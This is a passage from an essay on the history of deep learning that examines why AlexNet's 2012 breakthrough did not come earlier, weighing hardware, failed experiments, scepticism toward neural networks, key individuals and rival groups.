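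It is harder to settle whether neural networks won only because they suited the available hardware. The ImageNet contest ranked programs by their errors and did not restrict hardware, so teams with hand-designed features could use whatever computers they had. Those teams might still have done better if engineers had spent years developing chips and software for their methods. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

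A broader idea in the essay fits AlexNet better. Hooker calls it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families, and it holds that an attempt succeeds only if every requirement is met. Researchers had run neural networks on gaming cards since 2004, so the right kind of hardware existed eight years before AlexNet. During those years the cards became fast enough, and the labelled photographs and training methods became available.

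### The cost of failed attempts

Supercomputers existed long before cheap GPUs, but Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nobody used one to make neural networks work because finding the right methods took years of small but critical improvements, and no owner would have let a supercomputer be tied up for that long. Gwern credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with predicting in 1998 that owners would keep their machines for more prestigious work, such as physics simulations, until the same computing power became affordable.

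An earlier draft, reposted as gwern's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gives the full argument. A successful demonstration would have justified paying for supercomputer time, but researchers could produce one only after many failures, which also required a supercomputer. This changed when computing became cheap enough for them to fail repeatedly with almost no funding.

A second part of the argument is about competition between methods. With little data and slow computers, researchers get better results by building knowledge of the problem into the program. A general method that learns everything from examples looks worse then, even if it would win with a thousand times more data. It therefore attracts little money and few people, so it makes little progress, which seems to confirm its critics' doubts. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap" and concludes that earlier inventions, such as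 backpropagation in the 1950s or convolution in the 1970s, would not have made the breakthrough happen decades earlier.

Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gives an example of a failure that took too much computing time to repeat. Hinton visited Berkeley in about 1981, when Norvig was a graduate student there, and the students then built a neural network. It learned some toy problems, but on the first real one it ran overnight and for another day without settling on a solution, so they returned to programs based on hand-written knowledge.

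Gwern estimates that an expensive personal computer of the time could do 50,000 FLOP/s. Over two days that comes to

50,000 × 172,800 seconds ≈ 8.6 billion FLOP.

AlexNet's two cards could have done this in 9 milliseconds. LeCun's 1989 network took about 64 billion FLOP to train, roughly seven times what the Berkeley students had used when they gave up. Another two weeks might have brought a result if their method was sound, but they had no way of knowing whether it was, and two weeks is a long time to wait for a program that may contain a mistake.

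AlexNet's development supports Gwern's first argument. Sixty runs on ASCI Red would have cost about $40 million, and Krizhevsky needed a year of trial and error even though he started with fast code and experienced colleagues. But researchers could do some of the experiments at a smaller scale. Krizhevsky's program could train a small network on CIFAR-10 in 80 seconds, and someone with an office computer could have discovered dropout in 2005 by experimenting on handwritten digits. Cheap GPUs made trial and error much easier, but some of it could have started without them.

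The trap also describes research on photographs better than research on handwritten digits. The small photograph collections of the time favoured methods with built-in knowledge. On digits, neural networks were out of favour even though they held the record. In 2003, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 0.4% for a convolutional network, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison, though the latter was trained with simpler distortions of the digits.

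Gwern's explanation is harder to apply to speech recognition. By 2005 researchers had plenty of transcribed speech, and someone who knew which states the network should predict could have beaten the conventional systems with a small network trained on a gaming graphics card. Failed experiments would have been cheap by then, but hardly anyone was trying.

Gwern's argument is strongest against very early dates. It implies that the breakthrough should have come soon after a student could afford to run a suitable machine for months. One run of AlexNet took about nine weeks on a GTX 280 with 2009 code, and less than a week on two GTX 580s with Krizhevsky's code. By that reasoning, a breakthrough in 2010 or 2011 would have been no more surprising than one in 2012.

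### Disbelief in neural networks

Cheaper computing also meant that researchers had to convince fewer people. Training AlexNet in 1997 would have required the agreement of the managers of a nuclear weapons laboratory, while in 2011 Krizhevsky needed two graphics cards and a supervisor's support. Disbelief therefore matters most when it keeps people from getting expensive resources or from trying at all.

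Neural networks had a poor reputation by 2000. That year, according to Simard and colleagues, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers on support vector machines and Bayesian networks were more likely to be accepted. This correlation does not prove that reviewers were prejudiced, since the best researchers may already have moved to other subjects, but it would still have discouraged students choosing a topic.

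Yoshua Bengio describes this effect in his own laboratory in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*. He says that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to press his students to work on neural networks. They feared their papers would be rejected, and reviewers did reject papers with comments such as "We don't do neural nets anymore."

Hinton met resistance much earlier. He recalls in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning* podcast that his doctoral supervisor in Edinburgh spent five years trying to persuade him to give up neural networks. When he moved to San Diego, he found colleagues who thought them worth considering. But in the mid-1980s Hinton himself thought that backpropagation, which later made AlexNet possible, was "a silly idea" and that Boltzmann machines were the future. He therefore withdrew as an author of an influential set of books mainly about backpropagation,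 a decision he now calls a mistake.

According to the prologue of AlexNet's 2017 reprint, most computer vision researchers did not expect a network to learn to classify photographs just from examples and labels. They thought that people had to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote the prologue after they had won the argument, so they may exaggerate how firmly their opponents held this view.

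Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, was one of the doubters. He told Hinton that convincing the field would require results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. He and his colleagues regarded MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets, which helps explain why Cireşan's records on small images changed few minds. Their standard was reasonable, because a method that works on digits may fail on photographs, and until 2012 nobody had shown them that such a method could work on both. Malik later credited AlexNet's success largely to labelled data and GPUs, along with technical changes such as ReLU.

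Researchers could test a convolutional network in the open ImageNet contest without first convincing sceptical reviewers. Yet only 11 teams entered in 2010, and Understanding AI reports that the second contest attracted fewer entries. None of the 2010 teams reported training a neural network on the pixels, not even the one that included Hinton's former student Ruslan Salakhutdinov. These teams lacked suitable code or did not expect the attempt to be worth the effort.

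LeCun's laboratory was an obvious candidate to make the breakthrough first, and its network came close behind Cireşan's in the 2011 traffic-sign contest. In a passage quoted by Deep Dojo, LeCun says that his group had developed rectification, contrast normalisation and unsupervised pre-training, which let its networks match or nearly match older systems. He adds that large amounts of data, very large networks and fast computers made all of this "moot". Rectification still mattered, however, since AlexNet used ReLUs and gained a great deal from them. LeCun's account suggests that his group may have missed the breakthrough because it was improving networks for small datasets, when the largest gains came from moving to a large one.

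In an interview that Gwern quotes, Sutskever says that the ideas already existed, and that researchers needed labelled data, computing power and "conviction" that the combination would work. His own role fits this account, since he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet and Hinton was reluctant at first. But conviction could also mislead researchers. Andrew Ng's group was so sure of the value of large networks that it trained one with 11 billion weights, but its results on unlabelled pictures got worse.

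Skeptical researchers were persuaded fairly quickly once they saw evidence. When Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012, vision researchers were impressed but wondered whether other groups could reproduce them, and whether the method would work for finding objects within a picture. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted AlexNet's design to that task and achieved the best results on PASCAL VOC, a dataset the field took seriously. An equally large win in 2010 or 2011 would probably have persuaded people about as fast, so disbelief delayed AlexNet mainly by keeping the number of attempts small.

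### Three people who persisted

Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, credits three people who ignored such doubts: Hinton, who kept working on neural networks; Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet; and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who paid for CUDA. Lee had picked up the prevailing view himself in 2008, when he took an AI course at Princeton and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building at the time.

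Huang's persistence was expensive. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads declined for three years after peaking in 2009. If Nvidia had abandoned CUDA then, neural network researchers would have lost the tool that nearly all of them used. They could have gone back to shaders or to Stanford's Brook language, but that would have slowed them down, possibly by years. Another company might have seen the same opportunity, however.

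Li was probably the hardest to replace. No other group was close to having a million checked photographs in a thousand categories. She published ImageNet little more than a year after it first became possible to build it the way she did. Without her, researchers might have waited several more years for a comparable collection.

More people could have taken Hinton's place, since LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber also kept working on neural networks. But Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained in his laboratory, dropout was developed there, and his students helped bring deep networks into speech recognition.

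A story about three stubborn people who turned out to be right leaves out those who were equally stubborn and wrong. One reader of Lee's article went further and argued that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because the components of AlexNet did not work until someone combined them. That is too harsh, since LeCun's networks at one time read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz. But the reader has a point about photographs, because before 2012 the sceptics had seen no neural network that clearly beat their own methods on a large collection of them.

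### Several groups close to the same result

Several other groups had most of AlexNet's ingredients by 2011 or 2012, which suggests that it did not depend on a few exceptional people.

| Group | What it had done | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, 2011 | trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won the traffic-sign contest | ReLU, dropout and an attempt on ImageNet |
| LeCun's laboratory, 2011 | came second among the programs in the traffic-sign contest | an attempt on ImageNet |
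| Microsoft, 2011 | trained deep networks on hundreds of hours of speech | work on photographs |
| Google, June 2012 | trained a very large network on ImageNet's labels | shared weights and a more accurate method |
| Toronto, October 2012 | won the ImageNet contest | |

This timing suggests that conditions mattered more than individuals. All five groups benefited from faster chips or larger datasets that had become available within a few years. Neural networks also began to win in speech and vision at nearly the same time, although the two fields had different data and different competing methods.

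The groups were not independent, however. George Dahl brought methods from Hinton's laboratory to Microsoft when he interned there. Hinton's group knew of IDSIA's work on digits, and IDSIA had learned about max-pooling from Bonn. Because the five groups read one another's papers and shared students, their reaching the same point is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Losing one group also matters more when there are fewer groups. Suppose five groups are equally likely to succeed, work independently, and would need a year on average to produce the first success. Removing one raises the average wait to 15 months. With only two groups and the same one-year average, removing one doubles the wait to two years. Many laboratories could train neural networks in 2012, but among the groups in the table only Toronto and Google had trained one on ImageNet, and Google's method was much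 less accurate. Without the Toronto team, a delay of one or two years is therefore more plausible than one of a few months.

Without AlexNet, hand-designed methods would probably not have made the same advance, and another neural network was more likely to. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the ImageNet contest's first two years. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At 2.4 points a year, it would have reached the 16.4% that AI Impacts uses for AlexNet in about 2015. But that trend rests on only two results, and the best 2012 entry without a neural network had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the best result in 2011.

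Other laboratories built on AlexNet within months or years, but their speed is weak evidence that they were close to making the same discovery on their own. They had learned from Krizhevsky's paper both that it could be done and how to do it. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote after the Second World War that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.
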